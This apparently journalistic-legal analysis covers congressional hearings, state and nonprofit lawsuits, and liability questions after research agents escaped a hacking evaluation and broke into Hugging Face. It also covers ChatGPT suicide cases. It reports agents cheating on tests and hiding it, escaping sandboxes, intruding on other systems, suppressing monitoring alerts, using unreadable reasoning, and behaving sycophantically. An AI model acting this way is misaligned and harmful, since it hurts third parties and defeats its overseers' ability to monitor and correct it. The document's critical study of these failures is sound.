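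Blumenthal ended by asking when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. The timing matters because the committee could hardly have stopped the work that led to the break-in if it first learned of the break-in from the newspapers.

The third senator, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the senators by calling the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointing to the published report. In the same week, the company asked Congress for mandatory national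 rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI later answered the September letters or whether Hawley followed his with a subpoena.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the day before the deadline he had set for OpenAI's answers, so the senators could not count on having them. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). None of the five sworn witnesses worked at OpenAI, and the one who had previously worked there left before the break-in.

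Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that the agents' attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test and hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also said that agents now work so fast, and in such numbers, that detailed human supervision is often impossible and companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents, capabilities and how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

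Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use them. He told the subcommittee that AI systems are improving faster than the tools for monitoring and controlling them. As an example, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, when asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, made it three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require outside evaluators embedded in AI companies to test models during development and internal use as well as before release. Apollo offers monitoring tools and promotes embedded evaluators, so it has an interest in this advice. But such a rule would have covered the main model in July, while a check before public release would have missed it.

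Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, put most of the responsibility on competition between companies. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, and he gave about a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028. He argued that technology companies' "move-fast-and-break-things" attitude is especially dangerous in a field that is "more like psychology than engineering", because a company can easily mistake a temporary patch for a solution. The July models had apparently received some alignment training and achieved reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

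Kokotajlo also quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who admitted that he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. This makes the problem of many hands harder, because an employee who approves an experiment based on a model's summary has the authority to stop it but may not know enough to see why they should.

Of the witnesses' main proposals, only Kokotajlo's would directly limit research. Recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. Kokotajlo wanted the government to cut this share to, for example, 10%, and leave the rest for customers and safety work. In his five-minute statement, he did not say which agency should set the limit or how it would tell research from other uses.

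Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, spoke mainly about the potential victims. His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where a human attacker had help from an AI system. The AI pointed out the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. He said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Better defences would reduce the damage from an attack whether or not a person was behind it, but they do not excuse the developer, and the agents got into Hugging Face even though it had competent defenders.

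### Who should pay

Hawley spent much of the hearing on liability. He argued that AI agents are products and that their makers should follow the rule for any faulty product: "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, this rule would make developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause.

The bill Hawley announced the day before the hearing is narrower than the slogan. According to Roll Call, it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. In a case like the July break-in, a claimant would need to show what OpenAI's staff understood in May and June. Nobody outside the company knows that, so the answers to Hawley's letter would matter a lot to anyone suing under his bill.

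Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law offered several ways to address harm caused by AI. An injured party could sue under state negligence or product liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Ohm praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, for adapting well to new situations. But he told Liu that without a new statute there would be "a lot of confusing case law". Criminal law is less adaptable, because legislators wrote its requirement of intent with human offenders in mind.

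Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The July break-in would probably not have qualified. It injured nobody, and the agents took source code and credentials from a platform for sharing software, which a court might not regard as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless or that its product was defective. The proposal is a better fit for the examples Hawley used at the hearing, such as an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room.

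Liability is also an incomplete way to prevent accidents. The harm in July was small enough for OpenAI to pay for without changing anything. The disasters Kokotajlo fears would be too large for any company to pay for, and there might be no one left to sue. A duty to pay should make developers more careful about harms between these extremes, which are serious enough to justify it, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous experiment beforehand.

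The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety principles, which President Trump called "morally binding". The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists controls and audits it should adopt. The signers included Altman and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Blumenthal replied at the hearing that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

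The break-in supports Blumenthal on this point. OpenAI decided which agents to monitor, and no outsider could have noticed that it had left out the ones it was testing for hacking ability. An audit might have caught the omission, but only if it covered internal research and the auditor could insist on seeing that research.

The two sides were closer on disclosure. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about options for incident reporting, and several senators backed Painter's call for more public information. OpenAI had asked for mandatory reporting. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many incidents. A reporting law would help, but the company would still decide whether to continue or stop.

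### The argument about China

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa supported stronger safeguards but warned, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was also worried. He said policymakers faced a difficult choice because limits that China did not match could put the United States at a disadvantage.

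Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted this argument's assumptions about China. He asked why a government that has severely restricted the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents loose in an economy and society it controls so closely.

Gallego's reply works for rules on how agents behave, but Ernst was talking about a pause in development. The Chinese government has obvious reasons to keep agents from breaking into companies or organising among themselves, so the United States need not be alone in restricting such behaviour. However, a government could strictly control what agents do in public while its laboratories trained more capable ones as fast as possible. Gallego's point is therefore little evidence that China would match a limit on research, like the one Kokotajlo proposed.

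OpenAI could have avoided much of what went wrong without giving China a lead. Running the existing monitors on the ExploitGym agents would have taken some computing power and staff time. Waiting a few weeks before the July restart would have delayed one set of tests. The competition argument is stronger against a long pause or a large cut in research computing, but even there it depends on the two countries being unable to agree on a limit. Van Hollen had called in early September for urgent talks with China on safety rules and testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

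### Reasoning that people cannot read

Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand. Asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Developers could train other models to interpret the language, but he called that "very brittle".

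Hobbhahn had made the same point a year earlier, in an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 19 September 2025. He read out some of the model's reasoning, including the phrase "lighten disclaim overshadow intangible", and then asked whether a listener could tell from it if the model was scheming.

This was the closest the hearing came to blaming the technology itself. If people cannot understand a model's written reasoning, managers cannot fix the problem by telling staff to read more of it. Blumenthal's letter had gone further and questioned the design of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. He asked about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", terms for designs in which a network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI had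 disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable".

Neither problem explains the break-in. Investigators could read and quote the July agents' reasoning, but OpenAI had not been monitoring it, and Astra came out seven weeks after the attack. The concern is that if agents left no readable record in the next incident, investigators would find it much harder to establish what the group was trying to do.

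Even then, people at OpenAI would share the blame with the design, because they chose it and released the model knowing about the drawback. Blumenthal asked them why. There may be a good answer, such as a large gain in ability or a better way to monitor the model's internal state. But if a later Astra agent does serious damage and nobody can work out why, OpenAI will not be able to say that it didn't foresee the difficulty.

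### What the hearing added

The hearing added very little to what was already public about the break-in. In August, METR had published the main figures and the limits of its own investigation, and Casar had repeated many of them in his letter of 2 September.

Painter gave a new figure for the size of the test, about 10,000 agents. Earlier accounts had said tens of thousands. On the lower figure, the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board were 12% of the total, and the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 7%. Most of the agents stayed out of the attack, though many may never have found the board. This offers little reassurance to a developer that runs thousands of agents at once, because a small minority was enough to carry out the attack.

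The senators learned nothing about why the run continued after the alert on 27 June or who approved the restart in July, because none of the five witnesses could have told them. The hearing put expert opinion on the record under oath and showed that a Republican chairman was willing to oppose the White House on liability. It ended without agreement on what to do next.

The New York City Council had slightly more success in getting OpenAI to attend. On 5 October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified to the council under oath about AI risks in general. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council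 Hearing* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI received a subpoena but did not attend.

OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Menin grew frustrated with the companies' indirect answers, including those about who is liable when a model causes death or serious financial harm. Google's Alice Friend said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI." Ohm had explained to the Senate five days earlier why that may not be true of hacking. The subpoena threat got OpenAI to attend, but a policy executive probably knows little about what the on-call staff were thinking in June.

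The next Congress will be in a stronger position to question OpenAI. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto, but the president cannot veto a committee's subpoena. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the Senate changes hands. In August, OpenAI answered House Democrats' questions by pointing to published reports. Once Democrats control the House committees, they will be able to compel OpenAI's staff to testify.

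## California's lawsuit and the request for court-ordered changes to research

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the people of California. The defendants in *People v. OpenAI* are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The lawsuit lets the state's lawyers question employees under oath about the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, which METR could not do. If the state wins, a judge could also order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests its models, which no congressional committee can do.

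Bonta's office had first tried to get answers by subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. There was probably more than one, because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "subpoenas". According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively.

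OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The total also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In September, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour, while it and Anthropic were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of incidents between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

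By early December, there were no reports that a court had ruled on the state's claims or that OpenAI had formally answered them.

### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta's office argued in January 2025 that the law's "broad, sweeping language" already covered AI, according to WilmerHale's *California AG Issues AI Advisories* (2025).

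To win on fraud, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the July evaluations. If the company made that promise about its internal tests, this part of the case looks strong. The wording matters because OpenAI could argue that a general statement about monitoring described its products.

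The "unlawful" part of the statute covers breaches of other laws, so a breach of California's hacking law would count. The state claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. But OpenAI's staff may not have known what the agents were doing, and the state may therefore face a problem that Marcus Hutchins raised about hacking law in general.

The second claim is public nuisance. The state must show that OpenAI created a harmful condition that affected a community or a considerable number of people, and that the harm was serious enough to outweigh the social value of the conduct. Lawyers have used this doctrine against polluters and people who block roads, where many people are clearly affected. In this case, the agents broke into one company in July and, as far as its investigators could tell, opened five customer datasets.

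California responds mainly by pointing to risk. Its lawyers mention possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, none of which OpenAI's agents are known to have carried out. The complaint also makes a less dramatic but probably better argument, that businesses and the public have to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' experiments. Hugging Face and the many users it advised to change their access tokens have already borne such costs.

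The result on social value may depend on which activity the court weighs. Testing a model's hacking ability is useful because a developer needs it to know how dangerous its model is. But California asks the court to weigh the value of unsafe testing, which is much smaller because a monitor would not have spoiled the test.

California's courts have allowed broad public nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. In January 2026, another California appeal court declined to step in early against a nuisance claim over a lawful, commonly used product, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo Inc*. The Chamber had urged the court to reject such claims. The decision offers California only modest support because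 it just lets the case continue. But Bonta's claim would stretch nuisance law less in one respect, because he objects to how OpenAI ran its tests, while the PepsiCo claim attacks the mere production and sale of a product.

The two claims would support different orders. If the state proves only that OpenAI misled people, the natural remedy is an order to stop misleading them, and OpenAI could comply by admitting that it runs some tests without monitors. An order to change the tests themselves fits better with the nuisance claim or with a finding that the testing was unlawful or unfair, both of which are harder to prove.

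### Foreseeability and company culture

California Attorney General Bonta argues that people at OpenAI caused the attack and that talk of rogue AI distracts from this. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges in the complaint that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

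The best evidence that the attack was not foreseeable is how much it surprised everyone. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". But an unprecedented event can still be foreseeable, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have expected the general kind of harm, without requiring it to predict the details. OpenAI was running agents that it had told to break into software, and it had seen agents from its research environment get onto the internet. There was a fairly obvious danger that one of them might break into somebody else's software.

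The state overreaches slightly when it objects to OpenAI deliberately removing protections during experiments, because a hacking test requires turning the classifiers off. Its objection about monitoring is much stronger.

Bonta also blames a culture at OpenAI "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The restart on 7 July, two days after the company took a compromised server offline, fits this description. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the leaders believed they had fixed the flaw and did not know about the message board. Determining which explanation is right would require internal messages and testimony. The state has accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, which suggests that it wants more evidence from insiders.

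The state can win without proving its allegation about OpenAI's culture, which matters more for the remedy. If the problem was a missing monitor, a judge can order OpenAI to install one. But if employees keep tests running after an alert because they think their managers want speed, the order would have to cover who decides whether to stop a test and what happens to anyone who calls for a stop.

The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how OpenAI learned it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned this only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. According to OpenAI's report, an alert in its own research systems on 19 July led its responders to the stolen credentials, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. The state may be referring loosely to Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July, which did not name OpenAI.

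Both versions reflect badly on OpenAI, since even in its own account staff identified the attack a week after it ended. But the state's version makes it look as if the company failed to detect the attack at all, while OpenAI's shows a security system that worked late. The state's version also fits poorly with the rest of its case. If staff saw agents on the internet in May, as OpenAI's own timeline records, the company knew about a loss of control well before July. That is worse for OpenAI than learning about it from the victim, and Bonta's lawyers would do better to rely on the May evidence.

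### OpenAI's reply that other laboratories have the same problem

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major laboratories have found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

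The factual part of this reply is accurate. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems broke into places they should not have, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* adds Google. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may not remain the only company sued.

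The reply is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, though. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but they don't let the industry set the standard. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. It was not yet customary for tug owners to supply radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand observed that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

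OpenAI's position is worse than the tug owner's in one way, because it already had the equivalent of the radio in its chain-of-thought monitors and left them off for these tests. California accuses OpenAI of letting misbehaving models get out and not watching them. That is harder to excuse because every major laboratory has identified that models misbehave. If all the leading developers knew that agents cheat and escape, OpenAI knew it too.

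The reply would help OpenAI if the company could show that nobody knew how to prevent such an attack. A company is not careless for failing to take a precaution that does not exist. That defence may be available in a later case involving a model that hides its reasoning or disables its monitor. For the July attack, it conflicts with OpenAI's claim that its improved monitors would have caught the early activity.

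The objection that OpenAI is being singled out is stronger against an injunction than against blaming the company. An injunction would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. If it greatly slowed OpenAI's research, some of the work would move to competitors whose agents have also escaped, and the public might be no safer. This is a good reason to prefer an order that makes testing safer over one that only reduces how much testing OpenAI does.

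### The fine and the injunction

California is asking the court for civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and orders to change the company's practices. The main model was an internal prototype with no customers, so it is hard to say what profits OpenAI made from testing it. None of this would compensate Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case.

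The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counts each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties sought from the two defendants would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2).

The court may count violations differently. If each of the 700 agents that joined the attack committed a violation, the total is $3.5 million. Counting each of the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face logged gives about $88 million. The largest totals would probably come from the deception claim. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for the marketing of surgical mesh, based on the number of individual misleading communications. OpenAI's assurances about safety reached a great many people, so $400,000 is more an illustration of the method than a forecast. A judge can also set a penalty below the $2,500 maximum.

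An injunction could apply directly to training and testing, because the conduct California complains of took place there. Even a large fine would leave OpenAI free to run the next test however it liked. The suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI from running any evaluation in which agents use tools unless a monitor is reading the agents' reasoning. The order could also require staff to stop a run when an agent escapes its sandbox, and prohibit a restart until someone outside the research team has certified the repair. It would apply whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. Terms like these would have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June and probably prevented the restart.

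The court-ordered changes would also look a lot like the reforms that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI can change or drop its own rules, but it would need a court to lift an injunction. An injunction would therefore give a judge something close to a veto over unsafe research. The penalty for intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law is up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a judge can also hold people in contempt and jail someone who is able to carry out an order and refuses.

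OpenAI's best argument against an injunction may be that it has already fixed the problem. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, and the company has strengthened its safeguards and paused training of its most capable models. Judges are usually wary of this argument when the defendant could resume the conduct after the case ends. The state can also cite newer evidence. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

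That disclosure makes the order more necessary and harder to write. OpenAI could run a monitor as ordered and still have no warning if an agent switched it off. The order would need to require regular proof that the monitors work, perhaps by having testers stage an escape and time the response.

A final injunction could take years because the state has to win its case first. To change OpenAI's practices sooner, the state would need a preliminary injunction. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave harm. It could easily argue this against a ban on training, but would struggle to do so against an order requiring monitoring.

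California also has its own reasons not to want a ban. The Los Angeles Times reports that companies in the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom has helped turn a large budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta already has a line of communication with OpenAI through a 2025 agreement on its restructuring. In his suit, he asks for safer development, and he has been careful to say that the state values innovation.

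### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Seven weeks earlier, on 29 September, a small nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI at the same courthouse over the break-in. CNBC reported that the case appeared to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not suing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

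LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission or causes someone else to enter. It relies on AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, to answer the objection that the agents acted alone. The law prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

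AB 316 removes one excuse, but a plaintiff still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST points out that some agents' reasoning described what they were doing as out of scope and unethical. The law often treats an employer as knowing what its employees know at work. It is unclear whether a court would extend that rule to a program, but LASST would probably need it to, because there is no public evidence that any person at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

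The word "knowingly" is also a problem in the order LASST wants. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the request, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If that order had been in force in July, OpenAI could have argued that it had complied. LASST also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Those changes would do more good because they could apply before an agent escapes.

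Unlike California, LASST must also establish standing, because the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property itself. LASST's claimed loss is the "dozens of hours" its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. It says it gave three such briefings.

The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), ruling that an organisation can have standing when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. But the work must be separate from preparing a lawsuit. LASST's mission involves going to court, so OpenAI will presumably argue that the briefings were preparation for this case. The attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without showing any loss, so California's case will be unaffected if LASST's fails on standing.

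### Requests from other states and groups

Fifteen state attorneys general had also written to OpenAI to demand transparency. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of the letter, describes the model as "released" in July. The main model was internal-only, and an official who thinks of it as a release may look for a remedy that does not cover it. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, OpenAI cannot simply ignore.

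Florida has asked for the most direct control over research. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion for a temporary injunction in a case he brought in June, which is mainly about the safety of ChatGPT. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the first order he requested would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party.

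Uthmeier's main evidence is what OpenAI's own leaders have said. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council days earlier that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to tie it to the mast, and that he was answering its cry for help. He uses the company's words cleverly, but they are an argument for a general rule, and Pusateri replied that OpenAI wants policies for the whole industry. Executives will also give fewer public warnings if courts treat every one as a confession.

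Florida's motion also has a geographical weakness. The Florida statute provides for injunctions that take effect "throughout the state", as Tom's Hardware notes, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge might protect Floridians from a product but have little power over a training run elsewhere, a problem California's court does not have. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

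Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. On 12 November, several advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out does not apply to this suit. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models and argue that the companies have admitted they cannot reliably control them.

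### Could a court supervise AI research?

An injunction has to be clear enough that the defendant knows what it may not do, since people can go to jail for disobeying. The broadest requests do poorly by this standard. Florida's would apply to "any artificial intelligence models", including a simple spam filter. The eight states' condition is alignment with human values, for which there is no agreed test. The models that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests, so OpenAI might have believed in good faith that they met the condition.

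LASST's main request has a different problem, because it largely repeats the hacking law. Judges are often reluctant to order a defendant just to obey the law, since the defendant must already do so. An order that agents in a hacking test must have no route to the internet is specific enough for an engineer to follow and a judge to enforce.

A second worry is that judges don't understand AI and would lock in today's methods, but courts can appoint experts to help them. When the United States settled its competition case against Microsoft in 2002, the court's judgment set up a committee of three software experts who worked at the company and could examine its source code. A similar committee at OpenAI could read transcripts and interview staff without needing an invitation, which would address the main complaint about METR's investigation. It could also tell the judge when a safeguard had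 become obsolete. OpenAI restarted its evaluations within three days of taking the server offline, and courts rarely work that fast, so the order would have to state in advance when work must stop and leave the judge to decide whether it can restart.

OpenAI could also claim that an injunction violates its freedom of speech. Publishing research is plainly speech, and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech too. AI companies have begun to make this kind of argument. xAI is appealing in its challenge to a California law that requires developers to disclose a general description of their training data. According to 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know*, LASST and its allies compare the law to ingredient label requirements, which courts have upheld for decades.

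The free-speech defence would be strongest against an order that prevented OpenAI from publishing its findings or dictated what a chatbot may say. It would be much weaker against a requirement to isolate a server, because that rule limits what agents can do to other people's computers, regardless of the ideas the research expresses. A ban on training falls between the two, and no court has settled the question.

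OpenAI has also argued that courts should not regulate AI. In an earlier federal case, a Hawaii resident asked for an order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show that it was safe. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's essay in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that in 2023 a group of plaintiffs had asked a court to temporarily freeze the development of OpenAI's products.

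The argument has some force against requests like these and against the advocacy groups' suit, because a judge in San Francisco is badly placed to weigh the military and economic consequences of halting the country's most advanced AI research. Whether one company should monitor agents it has told to hack is a much more ordinary question, since courts have long decided whether a business may carry on a dangerous activity without using precautions it already has.

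## Deaths linked to ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of customers, whereas the model that led the attack on Hugging Face had none. Families have sued, blaming ChatGPT for suicides and a murder, and governments have sued over its alleged part in two mass shootings. Because the public was using ChatGPT's models, ordinary product controls could have at least some effect. Causation is harder to prove than it was for the July attack, because in each case a person's own act came between the software and the death.

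### Raine v. OpenAI and the September 2025 hearing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that its replies encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody at the company stepped in.

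On 16 September 2025, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died after long conversations with a chatbot from another company, Character.AI, also testified. Raine recalled that on the day Adam died, Altman gave a talk in favour of releasing AI systems and learning from feedback while the stakes were relatively low. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, off the market.

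This was a request for a product recall, and OpenAI could have met it without stopping any research. The family's lawsuit similarly asks for age checks, parental controls, firm refusals on self-harm and regular audits by an independent monitor, all of which concern what ChatGPT does once people are using it.

Many families have since made similar claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion to handle the first cases together covered the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48. There are now 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

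### A defective design or a careless company

The Raines claim both that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Liability for a defective design is strict, so it applies even if the maker was careful. The alleged defect in GPT-4o is that it agreed with users too readily, imitated human sympathy and kept people talking. Lawyers in the coordinated cases call this "sycophantic design", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

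A negligence claim is about how the company behaved. The Raines and Florida, in separate lawsuits, both accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's safety tests. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat a Google announcement by a day and cut months of planned safety evaluation to about one week. The state quotes an employee saying that managers "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

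The fault lies in the architecture under the first claim and in the organisation under the second, and either claim can succeed alone. A company can test a product thoroughly and still sell a defective one. For the negligence claim, the family also has to show that longer testing would probably have revealed the problem and led OpenAI to fix it. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that months of testing with short questions could miss.

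In April 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", a phrase Florida quotes in its complaint. This admission is less useful to the Raines than it looks, because OpenAI was describing an update released about two weeks after Adam died. It shows that OpenAI could make a model too agreeable by accident and fail to notice before release, but not that the version Adam used had the same fault.

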